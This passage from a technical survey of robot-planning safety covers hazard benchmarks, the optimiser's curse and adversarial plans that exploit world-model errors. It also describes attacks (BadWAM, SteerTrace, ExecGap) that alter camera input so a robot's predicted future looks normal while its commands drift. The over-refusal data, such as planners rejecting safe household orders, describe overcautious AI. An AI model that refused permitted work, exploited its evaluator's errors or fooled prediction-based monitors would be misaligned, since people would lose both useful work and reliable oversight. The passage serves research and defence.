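| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 31% | 72% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 93% | 28% | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 90% | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 73% | 35% | 43% | 11% |

Models do worse on plans than on single actions partly because a plan has to avoid every hazard, so small error rates add up. If Gemini 3 Pro met all 12 hazards in a home and missed each one independently at the rate it showed on single actions, about 0.992¹² of its plans, or 91%, would still be free of hazards. With a plain prompt, only 37% were. The same calculation gives 73% for GPT-5 mini, compared with an actual 30%. The calculation is rough because the hazards in the plans don't exactly match those in the single actions, but the gap is too large for accumulated errors alone to explain.

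Most of the failure in these stronger models seems to come from not using what they know. The test of single actions included a safety reminder and a direct question about safety, while the plain planning prompt contained only a request to do a task. That difference arguably makes the comparison unfair, but the plain prompt matches how people talk to household robots, since hardly anyone who asks for breakfast also asks the robot to watch for metal in the microwave.

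With help, Gemini and GPT-5 mini came close to the levels the arithmetic predicts. This isn't conclusive, because the guidelines summarised the benchmark's own hazards and may have supplied some knowledge as well as a reminder. Mistral-7B, by contrast, missed more than a third of the unsafe single actions, so it seems to lack much of the knowledge. Its 35% with a plain prompt isn't evidence of safer planning, because the model completed only 21% of the tasks, and a plan that achieves little has fewer chances to go wrong.

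SPOC compares how well models plan when the instructions state the safety rules and when they leave them out. It has only 25 tasks, five for each of five household hazards. The simulated robot has one arm, must search for objects it hasn't seen, and fails the task if it breaks a safety rule at any point. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, completed tasks safely in 28% of runs with the rules stated, but in only one run in 75 (1.3%) without them. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 24% to zero.

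I don't think ignorance or neglect explains all of that fall. A sensible planner can infer that it should close a tap, but not that the test allows it exactly three steps to do so. The 28% is more worrying, because in that case the instructions included the rules. Some of those failures happened because the tasks were hard. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 mini go straight to any object and ignore the limits of having one arm, its score with stated rules rose from 24% to 45%.

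Some planners in other tests also detect a danger and then ignore it when planning. AgentSafe, a benchmark of 45 adversarial scenarios, scores perception, planning and execution separately. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that many agents tested on AgentSafe could perceive hazards but failed to produce safe plans. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then produced plans that ignored them.

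A harmless-sounding instruction can also lead to harm if the model misreads the scene, a possibility raised by Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. The first version tested common-sense safety judgments. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which includes questions such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether to hand a child a hot coffee. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the new version draws on real injury scenarios and adds generated videos and tasks with physical limits.

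Models performed differently on text and on video, and had trouble keeping to the limits of a particular robot body. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, reports the main result: every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to combine those limits with physics and images. The benchmark gives the model its robot's limits as instructions, so not knowing them can't explain the violations. The model may still have misjudged a weight or distance in the picture and applied the limits to the wrong facts.

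### The cost of refusing too much

A planner can easily score well on unsafe orders by refusing nearly everything. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro caught almost every unsafe action but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. Adding self-review to the examples and guidelines made GPT-5 mini's plans safer but cut its task completion from 80% to 61%, so fewer of its plans were both safe and successful.

*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) introduces SafeAware-VH, a benchmark that pairs 400 unsafe household instructions with 400 safe ones that resemble them. Microwaving a metal bowl is dangerous but microwaving a ceramic one is fine, so a planner that reacts only to "bowl" and "microwave" will get one of them wrong. Because the instructions are short and the model must judge them before any planning begins, the benchmark mainly tests whether the model knows the effect of an action and thinks of it in time.

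Wang and colleagues compared eight models with and without a prompt to reason about safety first. They don't say whether the comparison used SafeAware-VH or SafeAgentBench, their two benchmarks. With the prompt, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 70% to 93% for unsafe orders and from zero to 24% for safe ones. The rate for Llama-3-8B, a small model, rose from 25% to 81% for unsafe orders and from 1.5% to 46% for safe ones. Some of the extra refusals must reflect information that the models already contained but weren't using. But Llama also began refusing almost half of the harmless orders, so much of its improvement came from a greater tendency to refuse any order.

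In their own method, several models debate the risk and another scores the arguments. With it, Llama refused 92% of unsafe orders and 28% of safe ones. Both figures were better than with the prompt alone, which suggests that Llama was telling safe and unsafe orders apart more accurately. On SafeAware-VH, they tried ten combinations of debaters and judge. The combination that refused the fewest safe orders, 3.5%, also accepted the most unsafe ones, about a third. The one that refused the most unsafe orders, 93.5%, also refused 12% of the safe ones. At that rate, a robot that receives thirty harmless orders a day would refuse three or four of them.

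Yin and colleagues met the same problem when they used GPT-4 to check each step of a plan before the robot carried it out. The filter blocked some dangerous actions, but it also refused many safe tasks and gave almost no benefit on long ones. Current models still have this problem. In AgentBoundary's software tasks, GPT-5.5 reliably avoided forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

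Refusal is also the wrong response to many household dangers. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes orders that are reasonable when given but become risky as the scene changes. Instead of refusing, the robot should take out the spoon and heat the potato. Safety prompts don't reliably produce that behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on IS-Bench, which tests such cases, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task.

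When a planner can't tell whether an instruction is safe, it is sensible for it to ask a person. In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by calling other software. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, claim better results than other leading models on separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also report that their model stopped a humanoid robot when someone approached and resumed once the area was clear. Asking for help would prevent harm in the case of the blue bottle under the sink, unless the person who answers is the one who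 wants to poison the guest.

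## Can a planner exploit the errors of its own model?

A language-model planner usually writes one or a few plans, but a planner that searches a world model may compare thousands. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the model overrates, even if the model is right on average. The robot choosing among twenty bottles was a small example of this.

### The optimiser's curse

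Suppose every plan open to a robot would leave it 10 metres from its goal. The model predicts this distance for each plan with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted distance, which is the one with the most negative error because the true distances are all the same. The chosen plan always leaves the robot 10 metres away, but its predicted distance averages about 6.9 metres when the planner chooses among 10 plans, 5.0 among 100 and 3.5 among 1,000.

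These figures come from 10 − 2*m*(*N*), where *m*(*N*) is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. There is no exact formula for *m*(*N*), but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴. For 9,000 plans the lowest prediction would be about 2.3. The illusory improvement keeps growing slowly as the number of plans increases.

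*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by their estimated value. In the example above, the curse causes only disappointment, because all the plans are equally good. It shrinks if the true values differ by enough. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation considers three options whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of one. When the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

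The curse does serious damage when the model is much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the robot has one familiar plan that truly costs 8, and the model predicts that cost exactly. All the other plans are unfamiliar and truly cost 12, and the model's predictions for them have the same random error as before. Each unfamiliar plan has only a 2.3% chance of looking better than the familiar one, but a more thorough search makes a bad choice more likely. The planner has a 21% chance of choosing a bad plan if it considers ten unfamiliar plans and a 90% chance if it considers a hundred, and it is almost certain to choose one if it considers a thousand.

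Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull every estimate towards its prior expectation. If all the estimates are equally unreliable and have the same prior expectation, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the planner makes the same choice. To choose better, the planner needs information about which of its predictions are less reliable.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

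The most common way to search a visual world model is the cross-entropy method (CEM). *DINO-WM* (2024) introduced a model that researchers search with CEM. It converts a camera image into numerical features with a pretrained vision network and predicts how an action will change them. The user gives the goal as an image. A plan's score is the distance between the features predicted for its end and those of the goal image, so lower is better.

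With typical settings, CEM works as follows:

1. Start with a broad normal distribution over sequences of actions.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it.
3. Have the world model predict where each sequence ends, and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, and refit the distribution's mean and spread to them.
5. Return to step 2, for 30 rounds in all. The mean of the last distribution is the plan.

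Searching for a plan of five model steps takes 45,000 predicted transitions (300 × 30 × 5), according to *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026). The robot doesn't move during the search, so nothing corrects the model in that time.

The refitting in step 4 makes CEM different from a single draw of 9,000 plans. If some of the 30 survivors owe their low cost to the model's errors, the next round draws candidates from around those same errors. The arithmetic of the curse assumes independent errors, so it is only a rough guide to what CEM will do.

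### Longer searches, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the usual planners on world models that other groups had released. They executed the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, inputs such as images that someone has optimised until a neural network misclassifies them.

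The clearest case is a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues tested CEM with DINO-WM on 148 of these problems. Its success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when the search ran for 60, even though the predicted cost kept dropping. Within 30 rounds, CEM had found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Tian and colleagues call this share, 52%, the adversarial rate.

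Two other tasks, with a world model called LeWM, showed the same pattern more mildly. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

Tian and colleagues also tested how reliable the model's ranking of candidates remained as the search went on. In round 10 on Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

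They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which weights its samples by predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number of the best. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none. So search often exploits the model's errors in these systems, but not always.

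Tian and colleagues found it hard to spot bad plans before executing them. They tried several scores on problems that CEM had already solved once, and measured each by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one (0.5 for guessing). The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end to the nearest training image did slightly worse than guessing, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. This makes sense because the search had optimised the predicted ending to look like success. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real images are.

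Adversarial plans were only slightly easier to recognize from the actions themselves. Some adversarial plans on Wall used larger movements than any in the training data, and limiting movements to the training range cut the adversarial rate there from 52% to 37%. The same limit left the rate on Cube at 16%, because most adversarial plans there combined ordinary movements into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

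### Earlier encounters with the problem

Searches were exploiting errors in simulators decades before visual world models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed virtual creatures by repeatedly selecting the best performers. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred swimmers in a simulator whose numerical errors built up during fast motion. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from nothing and propelled themselves through the water at high speed. The creatures he bred for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

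A later simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computation. Selection favoured tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps. The software then pushed them out again, and they moved across the floor by vibrating.

The same collection describes simulated creatures bred for speed that grew tall and fell over. This is a different fault, because the simulator predicted the fall correctly but the researcher's measure of speed rewarded falling. The stories are anecdotes, so they show that searches find such errors but not how often.

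In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the corresponding problem is called model bias. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, blame it for the limited use of methods that learn a model first. Many different models can fit a small set of observations. If an agent commits to one of them, its predictions outside the data are essentially arbitrary, and nothing in the model indicates this. The paper's method, PILCO, averages over all the models that fit and attaches an uncertainty to every prediction.

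Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as in effect an adversarial attack by an agent on its own model. They trained a neural network to predict a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, then searched for valve settings that would raise its output from 100 to 130 kmol an hour. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. The reactor didn't behave as the model had predicted, and its pressure went over the 300 kPa limit. In this report's notation, an ordinary search for higher output was enough to produce a plan for which Safe(T(*s*,*a*)) failed.

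### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

The usual defence is to make the planner avoid plans for which its model is likely to be wrong. One way to identify these plans is to use an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement *u*(*a*) is a rough measure of how unreliable a prediction is. The planner then minimises the predicted cost plus λ*u*(*a*), where λ sets the weight given to disagreement.

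Boney and colleagues penalised unfamiliarity instead. They trained a network to remove noise from recordings of the system's past behaviour. The network changes familiar sequences very little and unfamiliar ones a lot, so they used the size of the change as the penalty. They added this penalty to PETS, a planner that already used an ensemble, and tested it on a simulated running robot called Half-cheetah. CEM's average score rose from 10,955 to 12,967, although the scores varied by about 3,000 either way. A more aggressive search that follows the model's gradients failed completely with the ensemble alone but scored 12,796 with the penalty.

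A more basic weakness of ensembles is that every member learns the mistakes in the training data, so they all agree on the wrong answer. Planning for the worst prediction doesn't help when all the predictions are wrong in the same way. Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble of five predictors on Wall and penalised disagreement. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, but they did much better with another method.

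Penalizing unfamiliar plans can also make a planner reject good ones. The penalty usually comes from a learned network too, and Boney and colleagues acknowledge that a search may exploit that network's errors as well. They argue that their denoising network avoids this because of how it represents the data. Their experiments support the claim for the tasks they tried, but don't establish it in general.

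### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan comes with both actions and their predicted consequences, so one can test whether the two fit together. Tian and colleagues train a small inverse-dynamics network, which takes two successive states and estimates the action between them. They apply it to the states that the world model predicts for a candidate plan. If the plan calls for a large movement but its predicted states look like the result of a small one, something is wrong. They call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

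Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions, which complicates the comparison. In open space, an agent that moves right, right, up, up and left ends up in the same place as one that makes those moves in reverse order, so the order can't be inferred from the states at either end of the block. A network that estimates each action separately can therefore only predict an average, and the check would penalise good plans for departing from it. The total movement is the same for both orders and can be inferred from those states. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated the sum of the actions in a block explained 96% of the sum's variation, while one that estimated the individual actions did no better than always predicting their mean.

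The check therefore compares sums. For a plan of *H* blocks, let *s*(*a*ₜ) be the sum of the actions in block *t*, and *g*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) the sum that the network reads back from the predicted states on either side. The plan's inconsistency is

*r*(*a*) = (1/*H*) Σ ‖*g*(*z*ₜ, *z*ₜ₊₁) − *s*(*a*ₜ)‖².

The planner adds a multiple of *r*(*a*) to the predicted cost, rescaled in each round so that the units don't matter. It then ranks a good plan above a bad one if the bad plan's extra inconsistency, once weighted, outweighs its advantage in predicted cost, so the planner doesn't have to identify any single plan as bad.

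The table gives the results when the agent executes the final plan from start to finish without replanning. For MPPI, the researchers measured the adversarial rate on the average plan and success on a sampled one.

| Task and world model | Planner | Success alone | Success with check | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
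| Reacher, LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube, LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| PushT, LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| PushT, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
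| PointMaze, DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was significant in five. In the other six combinations it brought no significant gain, and success fell in most of them. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 problems, and not adding the check if the rate is low. On Wall and Cube, the check's extra network trains in 15 minutes or less and adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time.

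Results improved little on Reacher, where the actions are torques on the joints of an arm, probably because torques don't add up to a movement as simply as steps across a floor do. The check may also become less effective if the search runs long enough. Doubling the number of rounds on Wall lowered success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, still far above the 0.28 of CEM alone.

All of these checks compare a plan only with the model's prediction. A robot's plan to pour from the swapped bottle would pass, because the predicted states would show exactly the wrist tilt that the plan calls for.

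### Wrong labels and second chances

The most striking result in the table comes from an inconsistency in the released Wall data. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the position labels stored with them record only one. DINO-WM learned from both, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. CEM exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large. Prediction error on held-out data, the usual check, looked normal, so nobody training the model would have noticed the problem.

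After Tian and colleagues corrected the labels in the simulator and trained the model a little further, CEM alone succeeded on 0.82 of the problems and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same extra training on the original labels barely helped. Correcting the labels therefore worked slightly better on Wall than the check, which reached 0.76, although the difference was not statistically significant. The 52% probably shows how far a search can exploit one systematic error, rather than a typical rate for world models. The check is still useful because it recovered most of the loss without requiring anyone to know that the labels were wrong.

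Robots also rarely carry out a whole plan blindly. With replanning, the agent looks at where it has ended up and plans again, which gives it a chance to recover. On Wall, CEM alone reached 0.88 with replanning, compared with 0.39 without it, and the check added only 0.01. Part of CEM's improvement came from the standard replanning procedure for Wall, which stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get much worse. Under that procedure, CEM's first plan succeeded on 0.54 of the problems, and the second plan raised the success rate to 0.88. On Cube, the check still made a clear difference with replanning, raising the success rate from 0.70 to 0.81.

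All these tests took place in simulation, where an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again without harm. Replanning would have helped less in the reactor once the pressure was over its limit.

### ACID and other consistency checks

The round-trip check builds on *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), from a few months earlier. That method also infers actions from predicted states and adds the discrepancy to the planning cost, but it compares each action individually. *ACID* reports better planning across four world models and six tasks, including handling soft objects, and reports that the method can match the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation.

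Where a world model predicts one state per action, ACID and the round-trip check aim at the same target. They differ when one state covers several actions. Tian and colleagues built a version of their own check that compares individual actions, with ACID's reported weights:

| Task | CEM alone | Individual actions | Block sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, no replanning | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Cube, no replanning | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
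| TwoRoom, no replanning | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Wall, replanning | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Cube, replanning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom, replanning | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Comparing individual actions helps in most rows but hurts on Wall with replanning, as one would expect if it penalises good plans. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the rival method, which used its own network in place of ACID's, so it is better evidence about the choice of target than about ACID as a whole.

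*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to world-action models, which can produce a convincing picture of the future that the accompanying commands don't bring about. Its selector, WISE, picks the best of four candidates. It raised success from 6% to 24% on one simulated benchmark and from 75.1% to 78.3% on another. WISE combines three scores, one of which is consistency, and gives the most weight to predicted progress on the task. Choosing among only four candidates also reduces the risk of the optimiser's curse.

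Another approach is to change how the model is trained. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the predictor to compare the consequences of the action actually taken with those of alternatives, so that ranking actions by predicted cost comes closer to ranking them by real outcome. It reports smaller real planning errors and better planning with two existing world models, including LeWM.

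### How many failures come from exploitation?

A planner can also fail because its search never found a good plan, and then a longer search is the right remedy. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by comparing the model's predicted cost for a plan known to work with its predicted costs for the plans CEM tried. If the working plan has a lower predicted cost than all of CEM's candidates, the search was at fault. If one of CEM's failing candidates has a lower predicted cost than the working plan, the predictions were at fault.

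On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, most failures were search failures (29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM). On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the model never scored the known solution as better than the planner's choice. The cost function worked there when applied to the images that the simulator actually reached, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. On the model's predictions, its AUROC was only 0.54. Two models trained on data from real robots failed in the same way in a simulated kitchen.

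On the Wall task, Jia and colleagues classify 19 of 25 failures as search failures, while Tian and colleagues found their worst exploitation there. These results can both be right, because a search may drop a working plan for one that the model overrates and still miss another working plan that the model would have rated higher than either. Jia and colleagues would count this as a search failure, while Tian and colleagues would count the chosen plan as adversarial.

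When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, the real results improved only on tasks where search had been the problem. On Metaworld they did better without the model. They averaged the movements from the 30 recorded demonstrations that best matched the robot's starting and goal positions, then executed the average. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

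## How can a robot be made to move differently from what it predicted or commanded?

In the previous section, the world model computed each prediction from the adversarial plan, so the prediction was at least about that plan. A world-action model outputs its prediction alongside the command, and the two are less certain to match because an attacker can change the command a lot while changing the prediction much less. A robot arm also doesn't always make the movement that the software commands.

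The drink-serving robot may predict that its hand will reach the glass but issue a command that sends the hand towards the edge of the table, so the command doesn't match the prediction. Or it may issue the right command but swing wide because the arm can't move that way fast enough, so the motion doesn't match the command. Either mismatch can spill the drink, but comparing the prediction with the command won't reveal the second.

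### Robots that predict and robots that only command

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) make no explicit prediction that a command could contradict, so the only mismatch that applies to them is between the commanded and actual motion. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) describes their output as an action chunk, a short sequence of commands. Some VLAs also write out subtasks or reasoning as text, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but this text doesn't forecast what the camera will see.

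Some world-action models don't predict anything at run time. *Fast-WAM* (2026) introduced a model that learns to predict future images during training but outputs commands directly when in use. The training is meant to give the network a better account of how things move. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that, in models of this type, the part that computes the command makes little use of what the network learned from prediction. This happens without an attacker, so the weak connection between prediction and command seems to be partly due to ordinary design.

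### A normal-looking prediction beside a different command

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked three models from the Fast-WAM family. One outputs only commands, one produces commands and a predicted future jointly, and one predicts the future first and then works out the commands from it. Each time the robot plans its next chunk of commands, the attacker intercepts the camera image and passes on a slightly altered copy. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, but must be able to query the model repeatedly.

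The main test used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and ran each task 20 times. In the last column of the table, the attack is also meant to keep the predicted future close to what it would have been without the attack.

| Model | Success, no attack | Random noise | Attack | Attack, future preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 96.5% | – | 43.1% | – |
| Commands and future jointly | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
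| Future first, then commands | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The paper's main result is the drop from 96.5% to 43.1%, but the model it was measured on outputs no predicted future when it runs, so the result can't show whether a predicted future would have revealed the attack. For the two models that do output one, random noise within the same limit alone caused about three quarters of the loss in success. On RoboTwin, a second set of simulated tasks, the attack that preserves the predicted future lowered success less, from 93.3% to 87.0% and from 92.9% to 76.5%.

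The attack also preserved the predicted future less well than the paper's subtitle, "When World-Action Models Dream Right but Act Wrong", suggests. At similar attack strength, trying to preserve the prediction reduced its average distance from the normal one by 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, add that the experiments don't show that the predictions were correct or that the attack got past an independent safety monitor.

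In one run that Li and colleagues describe, the robot began sensibly and worked in the right area, then drifted, knocked over nearby items and failed to grasp the second object it needed. Small shifts in the commands added up over successive chunks, and failed runs accumulated much larger shifts than successful ones. Alterations computed for one of the three models worked nearly as well on another, though the models are closely related.

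*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It allowed an image change about half as large, at which the BadWAM attack had little more effect than noise. The attacker in *SteerTrace* has full access to the network's weights, prepares one alteration in advance, and uses it on every frame, task and camera to push the robot's hand in a chosen direction. This attack cut success on LIBERO from 94–100% to zero for three models, and to 11% or less for a fourth.

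They then tested how well the predictions matched what the robot did. Starting from 200 situations in LIBERO, they had one model predict the future and issue its commands, executed the commands in the simulator, and compared the predicted images with the recorded ones. Under the plain attack, the predicted future looked more like what the attacked robot did than like a normal run in 93% of cases, so someone watching the predictions had a fair chance of noticing the attack. When the attack also preserved the predicted future, the prediction looked more like the normal run in 93% of cases, although the hand ended up an average of 13.3 cm from where it would normally have been. The predicted images contained only 14% of the visual change that took place.

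In five of the eight models that Dai and colleagues attacked, the command can change even when the predicted future does not, because the part of the network that computes the command takes both the current image and the predicted future as input. The researchers restored the unaltered version of each input in turn and measured how much of the attack's push on the command disappeared. Under the plain attack, restoring the predicted future removed 61% to 94% of the push. The attack that preserved the future acted mainly through the current image in three of the models, where restoring the prediction removed only 9% to 15% of the push and restoring the image removed 87% to 99%.

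In the other two models, most of the push still passed through the predicted future, and the predictions were further from normal than under random noise. Perhaps a command that really depends on the prediction is harder to change without detectably changing the prediction too, but five models are too few to settle this.

A plausible prediction therefore doesn't show that the action is safe. Suppose the model would have issued command *a*₀ for the true image but issues *a*₁ for the altered one. Someone who inspects the predicted future is in effect checking whether Safe(M(*s*,*a*₀)) holds, while the robot carries out *a*₁. Even a perfect world model would not help, because the prediction is for a different action. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the prediction with the command, as the consistency scores in the previous section do.

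An odd-looking prediction doesn't reliably mean that the robot will do its task badly, either. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the earlier study *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* found that corrupting one model's internal representation of the future had little effect on how well the model did its task.

Both attacks alter the image digitally, between the camera and the network, and both were tested in simulation. Li and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a pattern in the room could have the same effect. They avoided real robots because they were searching for commands whose consequences they couldn't limit in advance. Their method is also slow. For the model that predicts jointly, each new alteration took 2.6 to 29 seconds to compute, depending on how thorough the search was, although the prototype spent some of that time collecting statistics. The fixed alteration in *SteerTrace*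 avoids the delay but still requires control of the camera feed. Someone with that much access might also be able to alter motor commands or sensor readings directly, which the next section covers.

### Why some movements are hard for an arm

A robot model usually specifies how the hand should move, such as five centimetres to the left. A controller must then turn the joints to produce that movement, and how well it can do so depends on the arm's posture.

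Take a flat arm with two links, each 1 m long, joined by an elbow. Let the upper link point along the *x* axis and let θ be the angle by which the elbow is bent, so that θ = 0 means a straight arm. If the shoulder turns at speed *q*₁ and the elbow at speed *q*₂, the hand's velocity is

*v*ₓ = −sin θ · (*q*₁ + *q*₂)

*v*ᵧ = (1 + cos θ) · *q*₁ + cos θ · *q*₂.

When the arm is straight, sin θ is zero, so *v*ₓ is zero whatever the joints do. The hand can swing sideways but can't start moving towards the shoulder or away from it. Robotics engineers call this posture a singularity.

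Close to it, the movement is possible but very inefficient. Suppose the squares of the two joint speeds, in radians per second, add up to 1. With the elbow bent by 90 degrees, the hand moves at 1.62 m/s in the easiest direction and 0.62 m/s in the hardest. With the elbow bent by 5 degrees, the speeds are 2.23 m/s in the easiest direction, which is almost exactly sideways, and 0.04 m/s in the hardest, which is almost exactly along the arm. These speeds are the singular values of the matrix in the two equations, and for this arm their product is always sin θ.

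Now suppose the joints can't exceed that combined speed, and the software commands the nearly straight arm to move its hand diagonally, at 0.3 m/s sideways and 0.3 m/s outwards. The sideways part takes hardly any joint speed, but the outward part would need almost eight times the limit. If the controller delivers the sideways part and as much of the outward part as it can, the hand moves about 38 degrees off the commanded direction. A different controller might slow the whole movement instead, which would keep the direction right but make the hand late.

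Limited motor strength can also make the hand hard to move in one direction but not the opposite one, whereas joint geometry affects both equally. The motors have to accelerate the arm's own mass and hold it up against gravity, so in a given posture they may be able to accelerate the hand quickly downwards but only slowly upwards.

### Steering commands into hard directions

In *ExecGap*, Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to turn these weaknesses into an attack on VLAs. They placed a visible patterned patch in the camera's view, designed to push the model's commands towards directions in which the arm moves poorly at that moment. A VLA's command is the closest thing it has to an inferred effect, so a large difference between the command and the actual motion is an effect mismatch.

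The attacker needs the VLA's weights, the robot's state, the geometry and dynamics of its arm, and recordings of successful runs. But the attack changes only what the camera sees, not the instruction, the controller or the robot.

The main simulated test used OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each, with 500 runs per method on each suite. The direction error is the average angle between the hand's commanded and actual movements.

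| Suite | Success, no attack | Direction error, no attack | Three older patch attacks | ExecGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.4% | 14.8° | 19.3–21.7° | 33.7° |
| Object | 76.4% | 14.8° | 24.7–27.7° | 28.5° |
| Goal | 50.2% | 18.3° | 33.5–38.1° | 39.8° |
| Long | 40.8% | 19.2° | 33.6–35.3° | 38.0° |

On the Spatial suite, the direction error more than doubled and success fell to zero. But the older attacks, which ignore the arm, also reduced success there to zero, so the success rate can't show whether the new method does more harm. The new method has a large advantage in direction error only on Spatial. On the other suites, the best older attack came within three degrees of it.

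Tang and colleagues also report an error in magnitude, the relative difference in length between the commanded and the realised movement. The attack raised it from 0.984 to 0.990 on Spatial. The value of 0.984 means that, even without an attack, the hand covered less than 2% of the commanded distance in each step, yet the robot succeeded in 86% of its runs. Either each command specifies a much larger movement than the controller is meant to achieve in one step, or the two lengths aren't comparable. Either way, the measure differs little between attacked and unattacked robots.

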